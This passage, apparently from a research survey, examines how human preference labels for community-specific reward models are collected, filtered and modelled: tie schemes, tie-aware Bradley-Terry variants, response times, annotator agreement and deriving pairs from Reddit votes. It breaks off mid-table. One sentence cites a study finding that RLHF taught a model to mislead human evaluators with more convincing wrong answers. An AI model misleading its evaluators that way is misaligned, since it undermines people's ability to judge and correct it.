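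### Labels that keep the reasons apart

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing LLM judges in seven languages. Annotators could choose response A, response B, "Tie" or "I am not sure", so those who couldn't decide didn't have to call the responses equal. The benchmark records only A, B and tie. The paper also lists how other datasets record preferences. REPA, a Russian benchmark, has separate labels for "both good" and "both bad", while HelpSteer3-Preference, which covers 14 languages, records ties and the strength of each preference.

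| Scheme | What it still mixes together |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | All four reasons, and real preferences as well |
| Single tie | All four reasons |
| "Both good" and "both bad" | A split forum and an unsure annotator, who have to go under one label or the other |
| Graded strength | A small difference in quality and a large but disputed one |
| Tie and "not sure" | Good pairs, bad pairs and split forums |

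None of these schemes has a label for a divided community. Asking how many out of 100 regular members would prefer A doesn't fully solve this. The answer is about 50 whether half the members love A and half hate it, or nobody cares and everyone would pick at random.

A follow-up question would separate the two cases. Annotators who see no winner could say whether members would like both responses, dislike both or disagree with one another, or they could answer "I don't know". If ties are as common as in ComPO, annotators would see the extra question once or twice in a batch of ten.

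### Should researchers limit ties?

ComPO limited ties to fewer than 10%, so an annotator who completed only one batch of ten would have reached the limit with her first tie. In practice, about 16.4% of the labels were ties.

One good argument for limiting ties is that annotators can press the tie key without thinking, and doing so usually pays the same as a careful choice.

The other argument is that a forced choice can record a weak preference that a tie would hide. If annotators who would otherwise call a tie picked the response the forum prefers 55% of the time, a researcher would need nearly 800 of those choices to distinguish their preference from chance reliably. ComPO's whole evaluation had 717 labels, and most of them were not ties. The argument is therefore much stronger for a large training set than for a small evaluation.

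The main objection to limiting ties is that annotators with no preference must sometimes pick a winner anyway, which adds noise to the data. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give examples from a dataset of conversations that Anthropic released, in which annotators had to pick a winner. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they want. Ten reward models trained on the dataset gave the two responses almost the same average score, with a gap of 0.0027.

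Another of their examples is less convincing as a tie. A user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists several interpretations, and the other covers poverty and homelessness in general terms. The average gap is zero here too, but the answers are quite different, and a literature forum might strongly prefer the list. An average near zero can mean that people have no preference or that they disagree.

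Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge*, a method for combining conflicting human and machine judgements, that the number of real ties can't be worked out from forced choices. Suppose forced choices favour A by 60% to 40%, and people who see no difference split evenly between A and B. The share of ties could then be anything from zero to 80%. For example, 35% might have preferred A, 15% preferred B and 50% seen no difference.

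They also simulated 1,000 comparisons, a fifth of them ties by design. With a tie label, their method recovered the tie rate. When they turned each tie into a random win, its estimate of the probability of a tie was still about 0.1 too low after all 1,000 comparisons. The simulation follows the assumptions of their model, so the proof is stronger evidence.

Forcing a choice can do more harm than adding noise, because annotators who see no difference may not choose at random. An annotator who doesn't know what r/AskMen users prefer is more likely to pick the response that is longer, tidier or more polite. If annotators had to break ties and chose the longer response 70% of the time, a forum with no preference would appear to prefer longer responses by 70 to 30.

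The way annotators handle ties could have changed the winner in the ComPO results. ComPO won 55.6% of the decided labels. If all of the 118 or so ties had gone to ComPO, its share of all labels would have been 62.9%, but if they had all gone to the baseline, ComPO would have lost with 46.5%. Splitting the ties evenly gives ComPO 54.7%, and if annotators flipped a coin for each tie, its share would probably be between about 53% and 56%.

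Researchers can discourage lazy ties without limiting honest ones by asking annotators to explain them. Mikhailov and colleagues required two or three sentences of explanation for every choice, including ties, so a tie took about as much writing as a win. Each comparison took 12 minutes on average and cost about $5 at $25 an hour, though this included judgements on five criteria. Requiring only a few words of explanation, and only for ties, would cost far less.

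Another option is to let annotators call a tie and then ask which response they would choose if they had to. For community judgements, this seems better than a limit. Liu and colleagues use this procedure as a thought experiment to compare datasets with and without ties, but it would also work in practice. If the forced choices match members' choices more than half the time, they contain information and belong in the training data. Otherwise, the researcher can ignore them and still has the ties.

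### How often do people call ties?

To set a fixed limit, the researcher also has to know roughly how many ties to expect, and published rates vary widely. In PRIMEAPE, annotators called a tie on 13.8% of comparisons for overall quality but on 94.6% for safety. Most of the responses were harmless, so a 10% limit would have forced annotators to invent differences in harm.

The rates also varied by language, although the six other languages used translations of the same 20 English instructions:

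| Language | Comparisons kept | Ties on overall quality | Ties on naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 200 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| French | 103 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| Spanish | 86 | 5.8% | 12.8% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 10.9% | 24.7% |
| English | 1,242 | 13.8% | 46.5% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Urdu | 200 | 33.5% | 41.0% |

Annotators almost always judged two French responses equally natural but almost never did so for two Hindi responses, probably because they had different ideas of when to call a tie. Fifteen people covered all seven languages and each comparison has only one label, so nobody can separate the habits of a few annotators from real differences between the responses.

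Annotators could also reject a comparison, for example if they weren't confident or if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes. They rejected 114 of the 200 Spanish comparisons and 97 of the French ones, but none in Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba. Some of the rejected pairs would probably have been ties, which may help explain the low tie rates for overall quality in Spanish and French.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues report similar tie rates for experts (15.9%) and crowd workers (13.9%), but they calculated these ties from scores. The original raters had scored news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The researchers averaged each rater's four scores for a summary and called a tie when two summaries had the same average. A quarter of a point was enough for a win, and requiring a wider margin would have produced more ties. The researchers conclude that experts and crowd workers interpret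 the tie option similarly, but this doesn't follow, because the raters never saw a tie option.

People and models also disagree about when to call a tie. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, had native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese check GPT-5-mini's comparisons of model responses, with one annotator per language. The annotator and the model differed on 67 of 292 verdicts. In 47 of these, one called a tie and the other chose a winner. In the other 20, they chose opposite winners.

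Yoon and colleagues describe those 47 as cases where both sides agreed on the direction but not on whether the gap was wide enough. That description is generous, because someone who calls a tie hasn't named a direction. Their figures imply that the two sides agreed 90% of the time when both named a winner, but that when at least one called a tie, the other did so only half the time. Some of the mismatch may be because GPT-5-mini answered on a five-point scale and the annotators had only three options. Even so, a tie looks like a much less dependable label than a win.

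Ties are even more common in arena-style tests, where users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer or call a draw. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that the models are equally strong, so they move the two ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that draws make up 30–40% of these contests. It also found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later outcomes by 1–3% across three datasets.

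Many ties seem to depend more on the question than on the models. Ties were about 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. If someone on r/personalfinance asks when a tax return is due and both responses give the right date, a researcher learns nothing about the forum from the tie. A researcher who wants fewer ties would do better to remove such questions than to limit use of the tie button.

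### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley-Terry formula, which converts a gap between two scores into a probability of winning, doesn't allow for ties. Statisticians extended it to include them in two ways around 1970, and researchers who train models on ties now mostly use one or the other. Both are easiest to write using the strength of each response. The strength of response A is s_A = e^(r_A), where r_A is its score.

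P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published theirs in 1967:

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + θ s_B)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) s_A s_B / [(s_A + θ s_B)(s_B + θ s_A)]

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences. She declares a tie whenever the difference she perceives falls below a threshold, represented by the parameter θ. When θ is 1, there are no ties and their formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Larger values mean more ties.

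Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, is:

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

P(tie) = ν√(s_A s_B) / (s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A s_B))

Davidson wanted the odds of response A beating response B to depend only on their strengths, however common ties are. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning, so ties are most likely between evenly matched responses. The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and when ν is 0 there are none.

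Davidson's parameter is easy to calculate from observed shares, because dividing the tie share by the geometric mean of the two win shares cancels everything else. For ComPO it gives:

ν = 0.164 / √(0.465 × 0.371) = 0.39

Chen and colleagues write the formula with 2ν in place of ν, so their value is 0.20. The gap between the models' scores is the logarithm of 0.465 / 0.371, or 0.23. Fitting the Rao-Kupper formula to the same shares gives a θ of 1.40 and a gap of 0.19. Both calculations treat all the labels as repeated contests between two models and ignore differences between questions.

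The two formulas agree about evenly matched responses, but not about responses that are far apart:

| Gap between scores | Chance of a tie, Davidson (ν = 0.39) | Chance of a tie, Rao-Kupper (θ = 1.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 17% |
| 1 | 15% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 9% | 5% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.5% |

A single value of the tie parameter ν may not suit every community in a dataset. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019), which extends Davidson's formula to choices among more than two items, points out that different settings need different values. In ComPO, ν is 0.58 for r/Conservative and 0.28 for r/AskWomen. These estimates are based on about 19 and 11 ties, respectively, so the difference could be due to chance.

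Neither formula was designed for a split community. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains a tie as either no difference in quality or a difference the judge can't detect. Neither explanation fits a forum whose members strongly disagree about which of two responses is better. If members report their own preferences, a divided forum may produce no ties, with half the labels for A and half for B.

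Zhang, Meng and colleagues partly solve this by giving every comparison its own tie parameter. Their model could distinguish a pair with four votes for each response from a pair with eight ties. But it puts ties, ambiguity and "effective equivalence" in one category, so its results wouldn't show why eight annotators had called a tie. It also needs many labels per pair. They had eight people per comparison, while ComPO kept three.

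### What training does with a tie

Developers can drop tied pairs, split them between the two responses or model them with one of the formulas above. Dropping them is common. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, Meta's family of models, who discarded pairs with similar responses before training with DPO. Dropping pairs wastes the money spent on labeling them.

Splitting treats each tie as half a win for A and half a win for B. A developer can do this exactly by including the pair twice, once with each response as the winner, and giving each copy half the weight. Forced choice can approximate this only by chance, because each pair gets one arbitrary winner, which the model may learn.

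Liu and colleagues worked out that if the Rao-Kupper formula is true but annotators have to break ties at random, the learned gap between two responses' scores is always smaller than the real one, even with unlimited data. The gap shrinks more when ties are more common. At ComPO's θ of 1.40, it shrinks only from 0.194 to 0.189. At a θ of 3, where evenly matched responses tie half the time, a true gap of 1 shrinks to 0.77.

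Dropping ties causes the opposite error under the same formula, making the same true gap of 1 look like 1.47. Under Davidson's formula, dropping ties causes no error, because the odds of one response beating the other don't depend on ties. So whether dropping ties is harmless depends on which formula describes the annotators better, and no study has tested that on community judgements.

For datasets that already lack ties, Liu and colleagues propose a correction to the training loss that undoes the shrinkage. The correction relies on annotators breaking ties at random. If they favour longer responses, it would enlarge that bias along with the real preferences. Liu and colleagues also trained models on data with ties, and the Rao-Kupper version significantly outperformed the ordinary one. But language models had labelled those ties, because datasets with human-labelled ties were scarce and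 new labels were expensive.

Chen and colleagues built both formulas into DPO. For a pair with a winner, training widens the gap between the responses, as in standard DPO. For a tied pair, it pushes the gap towards zero, more strongly in the Rao-Kupper version. They tested this on translation and on summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

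Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring version labelled as the winner, made the models worse. This labelling treats ties much as a forced choice would. The best models all came from clear pairs alone. With either tie formula, adding the tied pairs no longer reduced quality, though it did little to improve it.

Adding ties also kept the trained models closer to the reference model, the frozen earlier copy that DPO starts from. The theory predicts this, because two equally good responses give no reason to change how likely one is relative to the other. Some developers will want this effect, because a model that drifts too far from its starting point can lose other abilities. Chen and colleagues didn't use human ties either, so their results don't show how a model would respond to ties that annotators called for four different reasons.

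*Reward Lightning* (2026) describes a reward model for generated video that was similarly trained on ties. Reward models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss often gave tied videos clearly different scores. The tie-aware loss brought those scores closer together while keeping large gaps where there was a clear winner. Its tie parameter was 5. If this is Rao and Kupper's θ, evenly matched videos should tie two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-sixth at the value fitted to ComPO. Chen and colleagues chose a θ of 3 by assuming that evenly matched responses tie half the time. A developer with community labels could estimate θ or ν from them instead of borrowing a value.

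All of these methods teach a model to give tied responses similar scores. That is right when both responses are good, but when both are bad, it leaves out the most useful fact, which is that they are bad. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a pair that r/AskHistorians would delete has the same effect as a pair it would celebrate. Developers would need a separate "both bad" label to know that they should find better responses.

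If the annotator couldn't tell which response the forum would prefer, developers shouldn't count the pair as a tie, because that would teach the model that the forum is indifferent. If the forum is split, equal scores are correct as an average but hide the disagreement. Developers can keep the split pair in training, but they need to record the reason for the tie with it if they want the model to treat a divided forum differently from an indifferent one.

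## How reliable are the labels, and what do time and filtering do to them?

A label is worth interpreting only if the annotator read both responses. ComPO's annotators took between 3 and 20 minutes for a batch of ten questions, or 18 seconds to 2 minutes per question on average. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 75 words in 18 seconds. The r/AskWomen item about feminist books has about 70 words, counting the post and both responses, so even the fastest annotator could have read an item that short, but not two full-length r/AskHistorians answers.

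Other studies allow very different amounts of time. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which examines the quality of reward models, paid annotators $0.05 per label and expected each label to take 20 seconds. That comes to $9 an hour, or twice as much for someone who takes 10 seconds. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had annotators judge answers to legal questions, some with documents of more than 100 pages, and told them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. They had no tie option, even if the choice felt like a coin toss.

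Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators under time pressure may judge by superficial features. They recommend reviewing unusually fast labels and using a pay structure that doesn't penalise careful work. ComPO paid a fixed amount per batch, which did penalise careful work. Some pairs are easy, however, so a fast label isn't always careless.

### What a fast answer can mean

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence. In the version that most of the work on preference learning uses, the evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed that depends on how much better it is, with random noise along the way. The person chooses when the evidence for either option reaches a threshold. If g is the gap in value between options A and B, and a is the threshold, then:

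P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ag))

average decision time = (a / g) × tanh(ag)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as a positive input grows. If the gap is zero, the average time is a². The first formula is Bradley-Terry again, with the gap multiplied by 2a. With a threshold of 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

| Gap in value | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time |
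|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 3, the choices hardly change, but the time falls by almost a third. Time can therefore show how strong a preference is when the choices alone can't.

A researcher can't tell from one fast label whether the pair was easy or the annotator was hasty. A hasty annotator with a threshold of 0.5 has a decision time of 0.23 on a pair with a gap of 1, which is less time than a careful annotator needs for a gap of 3. The hasty annotator picks the better response on such pairs only 73% of the time. Collecting labels from several annotators on the same pair helps, because the annotators should nearly all agree if the pair was easy.

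The model also implies that annotators take longest on close pairs. A time limit therefore mostly affects the pairs on which they are least consistent, and if they can't mark a tie, many of those labels will be little better than guesses.

### Does response time work in practice?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, fitted this model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times. They then simulated an algorithm that tries to identify a person's favourite option from their choices between pairs. It made fewer errors when it also used response times. In separate tests on artificial data, response times helped when preferences were strong but added little when they were weak.

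Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, used about 500,000 images that models had generated from text prompts. But they simulated both the choices and the response times, using the same psychological model that their method assumes. Their experiments show that the mathematics works if people behave as the model describes, but not whether people do, which is what most needs testing.

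In the most relevant test, which used real labels, response time was not a useful signal of how strongly annotators preferred a response. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared language model responses, with four labels for each pair. They ranked each annotator's comparisons by speed, treating faster answers as stronger preferences, and trained reward models on these rankings. Agreement among the four annotators was much more useful, and raised the reward models' score on a general benchmark by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. Using annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

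Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that response times failed because MultiPref's annotators also spent time rating strength, judging several qualities and justifying their choices. ComPO's form was simpler, so times might have been more informative there. But annotators also need time to read, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that reading time may depend on the text. Two 150-word responses take over a minute to read at an ordinary speed, so differences in annotators' times may mostly reflect the length of the text. Li and colleagues add that crowd workers' attention varies, which makes their times less reliable.

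None of these studies tested the effect of making annotators slow down. Two rely on simulated choices, and the third is correlational, using labels from people who worked at their own pace. A researcher could test this by having annotators judge pairs of real comments, hiding the answer buttons from a random half of them until they had had time to read, and checking whether the delay helped them predict the votes. Detecting a ten-point improvement would take about as many judgements as the browsing experiment.

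Until then, response times are most useful for finding labels that were given too quickly for the annotator to have read the item. The researcher can divide an item's word count by a fast reading speed and review any label that took much less time than that. This won't catch a program that waits a plausible time before answering, or a person who pastes both responses into a chatbot. GPT-4 and ComPO's annotators disagreed on 30% of questions, too often for most of the annotators to have copied GPT-4's answers, though they could have used a different model.

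### Keeping the annotators who agree

Kumar and colleagues hired four to six annotators for each batch and kept the three who agreed most. This filter removes some careless work. Suppose three annotators pick the forum's favourite 80% of the time and a fourth clicks at random. If each answers ten questions, the filter would remove the random clicker about 70% of the time and one of the careful annotators the rest of the time.

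But the filter also creates agreement where there was none. Suppose all four annotators flip coins between A and B. On each question, there are three possible outcomes:

| How the four coins fall | Probability | Which groups of three agree completely |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 1/8 | Every group |
| One differs from the other three | 1/2 | Only the group without the person who differs |
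| Two against two | 3/8 | None |

Over ten questions, the four annotators will, on average, all agree on 1.25 and split three to one on five. Each annotator would be the odd one out 1.25 times if those splits were spread evenly, but by chance the one who differs most often does so about 2.5 times on average. Dropping that person leaves three annotators who all agree on about 3.7 of the ten questions, compared with 2.5 for any three chosen in advance.

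On the other 6.3 questions, one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. Observed agreement is therefore (3.7 + 6.3 / 3) / 10, or 0.58, and with chance agreement of 0.5, kappa is 0.16. (Fleiss' formula estimates chance agreement from the labels themselves, which lowers kappa to about 0.15 for a forum with 30 questions.) With six annotators, there are 20 possible groups of three to choose from, and the best will have a kappa of roughly 0.3, even though all of these labels are coin flips.

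The increase is about as large when annotators do better than guessing. If everyone picks the favourite 75% of the time, the true kappa is 0.25, but keeping the best three of four annotators raises the measured kappa to about 0.41. ComPO's mean kappa of 0.36 might therefore have been about 0.2 without the filter, if the annotators were all equally careful. If some were careless, part of the increase is a real improvement. The two lowest kappas, 0.262 for r/povertyfinance and 0.276 for r/AskALiberal, could have come from pure guessing if most of those batches had six annotators. Kumar and colleagues don't report how many did.

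The filter also discards information. In MultiPref, agreement among all four annotators was the best available measure of preference strength. Removing the fourth annotator because she disagreed makes contested pairs look clearer than they are. If she disagreed because she knew a part of r/Conservative that the other three didn't, the filter has removed the most useful annotator.

### Filtering at a larger scale

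NVIDIA's researchers filtered annotations in a similar way for *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of model responses rated by about 1,000 annotators. Three annotators first scored each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness. If their helpfulness scores were more than two points apart, two more people rated the response, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so only about a fifth needed the extra two.

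| Agreement | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements, including the choice of three | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping the most disputed responses | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

These are weighted kappas, which penalise large differences more than small ones, so they aren't comparable with ComPO's. Much of the first increase may be genuine, because during the same period the researchers clarified how their guidelines applied to difficult cases, and at least two people reviewed every annotation. The company that supplied the annotators also removed those it didn't trust and those who consistently disagreed with others. Nobody can say how much each change contributed.

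The second increase is easier to interpret. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.706 to 0.791 because Wang and colleagues dropped the data (about 10%) on which annotators' helpfulness scores were still more than two points apart, not because annotators became more careful. The researchers recognised that some of the disagreement might be a matter of taste, so they chose the two-point limit as a compromise. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations.

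For general helpfulness, this may be worth the lost data, since many of the dropped ratings were probably mistakes. It is riskier for community judgements. A rule like this would drop a response that half of r/povertyfinance loves and half hates, even though the split shows a real disagreement within the forum.

Removing annotators who consistently disagree with the others is safer than keeping the three who agree most in each small batch, because luck matters less over more questions. If four annotators each labelled 100 questions by flipping a coin, keeping the three who agreed most would raise kappa by only about 0.05. Removing consistent dissenters would still exclude people with a real minority view, even if they worked carefully.

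### Finding careless work without using agreement

A fairer way to find careless annotators is to use questions with obvious answers, such as a choice between a response that answers the post and one from a thread about something else. Passing doesn't depend on the annotator's view of the forum, so people with minority views remain in the data. If careful annotators get 95% of these questions right, a pass mark of eight out of ten will admit 99% of them and only about 5% of people who click at random. Ten checks would double the length of a ComPO batch, but a researcher could put two in each of five batches.

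These checks catch only inattention. A chatbot would pass them, and a careful annotator can pass them and still be fooled by a persuasive wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained evaluators and tested their skills, yet their error rate rose after RLHF made the model's answers more convincing.

To test whether the labels are right, researchers would still need real comment pairs with known votes. They should then report agreement before and after any exclusions, and separately report accuracy against those votes. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on very long videos, reports agreement and accuracy separately. Three annotators judged each pair of answers, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.781. Of their individual choices, 93.0% matched the answer the researchers had designed to win.

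### Three labels on one question

ComPO's evaluation has 717 labels, three for each of 239 questions. If ComPO gives a good answer to one question and the baseline gives gibberish, all three annotators will probably choose ComPO, so the second and third labels add little evidence about which model is better in general. Treating the three labels as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

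The usual correction multiplies the variance by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The correction is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per question and ρ is the correlation between labels on the same question. Kappa is a rough estimate of ρ. On r/Conservative, annotators gave three labels to each of 29 questions, choosing ComPO 44 times and the baseline 24 times, with 19 ties. With a kappa of 0.31, the correction is 1 + 2 × 0.31, or 1.62.

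| r/Conservative | Labels treated as independent | Corrected for three labels per question |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of labels | 87 | 54 |
| ComPO's lead | 23 points | 23 points |
| Standard error | 9.2 points | 11.7 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 5 to 41 points | 0 to 46 points |
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The lead is the share of labels for ComPO minus the share for the baseline. The result looks fairly solid without the correction but borderline with it. r/Conservative was also one of eight forums, and if the two models were equally good in all of them, there would still be about a one in three chance that at least one showed a difference at this level. Kumar and colleagues singled out r/Conservative after seeing the results, so the claim needs stronger evidence than if they had named the forum beforehand.

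Filtering makes the problem worse, because choosing annotators who agree makes the remaining labels more alike, so each extra label adds less information. Correcting for the annotators themselves would widen the interval further, because the same three people judged every question in a batch, and at most nine people produced all 87 labels. If several of them just liked longer responses, the lead might reflect that taste more than the forum's, and nobody can check this without the individual labels.

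The evidence for ComPO's overall lead is a little stronger. The lead is 9 points across all eight forums, with an interval of 3 to 16 points if the labels are independent and 1 to 18 points after the correction.

A researcher with a fixed budget can reduce this problem by labelling more questions with fewer people on each. At the same correlation of 0.31, 90 labels are worth:

| Questions | Labels on each | Effective number of independent labels |
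|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 90 |
| 45 | 2 | 69 |
| 30 | 3 | 56 |
| 18 | 5 | 40 |
| 9 | 10 | 24 |

Even an unlimited number of annotators on 29 questions would provide only as much information as about 94 independent labels. So the best way to find out which of two models a forum prefers is to collect one label on each of many questions. Kumar and colleagues had only 36 test questions for r/Conservative and would have needed more posts to do this. But with one label per question, a researcher can't measure agreement or see which questions are contested. A sensible compromise is to collect one label on most questions and five or ten on a random subset.

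### Why annotators disagree

Even careful annotators who know the forum would sometimes disagree. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how Reddit moderators make decisions, cites an audit in which pairs of moderators of a large discussion forum disagreed on whether comments broke its rules in 23% of 222 cases, for a kappa of 0.46. These moderators had written rules, a yes-or-no question and long experience of the forum. Outsiders who guess which of two responses would be more popular have none of these advantages, so a kappa well below 0.46 would not be surprising.

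Low agreement has three main causes, and each calls for a different response. If annotators are careless, the researcher should replace them. If the pair is hard, she can add annotators or accept a tie. If the community is divided, she should record the disagreement as a finding. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes label noise, where annotators make mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where a detailed answer suits one user and seems too long to another.

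One round of labels can't separate these causes. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A and 40% choose B. This could be because 60% firmly believe A is better and 40% firmly believe B is, or because nobody is sure and each person would choose A six times out of ten. In both cases, two annotators will give the same label 52% of the time.

Showing people the same pair again, some days later and mixed in with new ones, distinguishes the two:

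| Cause | Same person, asked twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Firm views, divided 60 to 40 | Nearly 100% agreement | 52% agreement |
| A hard pair, with everyone leaning slightly towards A | 52% | 52% |
| Careless clicking | 50%, on easy pairs too | 50%, on easy pairs too |

A person's standards can drift over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this drift as another source of error and suggests tracking it with regular calibration tasks. Unlike carelessness, drift should push many of someone's repeated labels in the same direction, such as towards shorter answers.

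The first row needs careful interpretation when the annotators are outsiders. If they firmly disagree about what r/AskALiberal would prefer, they have different ideas of the forum, but its members may still agree with each other. Only members' reports of their own preferences can show that they disagree.

Three labels are also too few to tell whether members are divided over a pair. If 60% of members prefer A, three randomly chosen members will split two to one 72% of the time. If 90% prefer A, they will still split two to one 27% of the time. Ten members distinguish these cases much better, since at least nine will agree 74% of the time when 90% prefer A, but only 5% of the time when 60% do.

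### Which questions need more annotators?

Collecting ten labels on every question would be expensive, so a researcher might prefer to collect that many only on the questions that need them. Koshy and colleagues built a tool that does this for moderators. A language model predicts how each moderator on a team would rule on a comment, and the tool recommends a panel when the moderators seem likely to disagree.

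To test the idea, they had 34 crowd workers apply r/changemyview's rule against rudeness and hostility. On 200 test comments, the workers also predicted whether at least five of six other people would agree, and earned 10 cents for each correct prediction. They were right 62% of the time, and so was the model. But the published figures imply that about 61% of the comments produced that much agreement, so someone who always predicted agreement would have done almost as well.

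When the workers predicted a dispute, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 39% for choosing comments at random. They still missed 60% of the disputes. Annotators' sense of which questions are controversial is therefore a poor basis for deciding where to spend money.

A better strategy was to have one person judge each comment and the model predict what most people would decide. If the person and the model differed, the comment went to a second person, and to a third if the two people disagreed. Koshy and colleagues simulated this on a large dataset with five toxicity ratings per comment. Sending just over 30% of comments to a panel gave decisions about as consistent with the majority as sending all of them. On the r/changemyview comments, matching that consistency took about 60%, perhaps because the model was trained on only 3,280 labels.

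Sending the most controversial comments to a panel hardly improved the decisions on the toxicity data. If people are split 55 to 45, one person picks the majority's side 55% of the time, and a panel of three does so only 57% of the time. If the split is 80 to 20, the panel raises this from 80% to 90%. Extra annotators help most when there is a clear majority and the first person disagreed with it.

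For community judgements, a researcher could collect one label per question, compare it with an LLM judge's choice and add annotators where the two differ. If they differed as often as GPT-4 and ComPO's annotators did, the extra cost would be moderate. But the annotator and the judge might share a mistaken idea of the forum, in which case they would agree and the researcher would not recheck the question. Adding annotators to a random sample of the questions on which they agree would show how often this happens.

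A researcher who wants to know where a forum is divided should choose the questions that a model expects to be controversial, because Koshy and colleagues found that this uncovered more disagreements than choosing at random. She should have about ten members label each question and keep every label, including those from people who disagree with everyone else.

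## How do these protocols affect the data that trains reward models?

The studies discussed so far mostly use human community judgements to evaluate models rather than train them. Kumar and colleagues trained ComPO on 1,371,271 pairs of Reddit comments labelled by votes, and used their 717 human labels only to compare the finished models. Lin and Wei used human labels to check a panel of LLM judges, as did Gerard and Volkova. In *VALUESCOPE*, a study of norms in 13 subreddits, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label 450 pairs of comments for each aspect of style, such as politeness. They used these labels to check GPT-4, whose own labels trained their models of style.

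Cost probably explains much of this. ComPO estimates a minute per comparison at $15 an hour, or about 25 cents per human label. Labelling every ComPO training pair once would have cost about $343,000, while the votes were free.

Human labels can affect a reward model even when it isn't trained on them, because researchers use them to decide whether to trust vote-derived pairs or an LLM judge. Researchers could also train on the labels directly, in which case every annotator mistake would enter the training data.

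### From votes to pairs

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2022, established the method for turning votes into preference pairs. Kumar and colleagues followed its rules for ComPRed, the dataset behind ComPO. They compared direct replies to the same post and kept a pair only if the later reply scored at least twice as high as the earlier one. They also kept at most five pairs from each thread.

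The timing rule is there because early comments have longer to collect votes. If a later comment overtakes an earlier one anyway, its lead is better evidence that people preferred it. Here is an invented thread:

| Comment | Posted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 120 |
| B | 9:20 | 30 |
| C | 11:00 | 70 |
| D | 13:00 | 20 |

Four comments make six possible pairs, but only one remains, with C preferred over B. Comment A has the highest score in the thread, but the rule excludes all three of its pairs because A was posted first.

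Under this rule, the first comment in a thread can only appear as a loser and the last only as a winner. The reward model's input doesn't include posting times, but the text may reveal them. Phrases such as "as others have said" occur in later comments, so a model might learn to reward them.

The rule drops pairs in which a good answer came late and got fewer votes than an earlier, worse one, as can happen to Dennis McClendon's answers on r/AskHistorians. This keeps a wrong label out of the data, but the model doesn't learn that the late answer was better.

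As stated, the rule also sets no minimum score, so one voter could decide a label. For example, a later comment with two points would count as preferred over an earlier one with one point.

Kumar and colleagues then removed comments that contained links, comments that had changed or disappeared since posting, and pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. These are sensible ways to get clean text, but they remove much of what makes r/AskHistorians distinctive from the data meant to teach a model about it. They exclude answers that link to their sources, and presumably most of the jokes that moderators deleted. The six-paragraph answer about medieval snails and the two-sentence pun couldn't form a pair because their lengths differ too much.

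The training pairs are also spread unevenly across topics. The 37 subreddits about gender and sexuality supply 52% of them, and the five about history supply 2%.

### What else do votes record?

Earlier votes influence later ones. Glenski and Weninger (2016) measured this effect in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* by voting at random on Reddit for five months. Every two minutes, one program picked a new post and another picked a new comment from a rising thread. Each item got an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the programs recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

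| Random vote | Effect on posts' average final score | Effect on comments' average final score |
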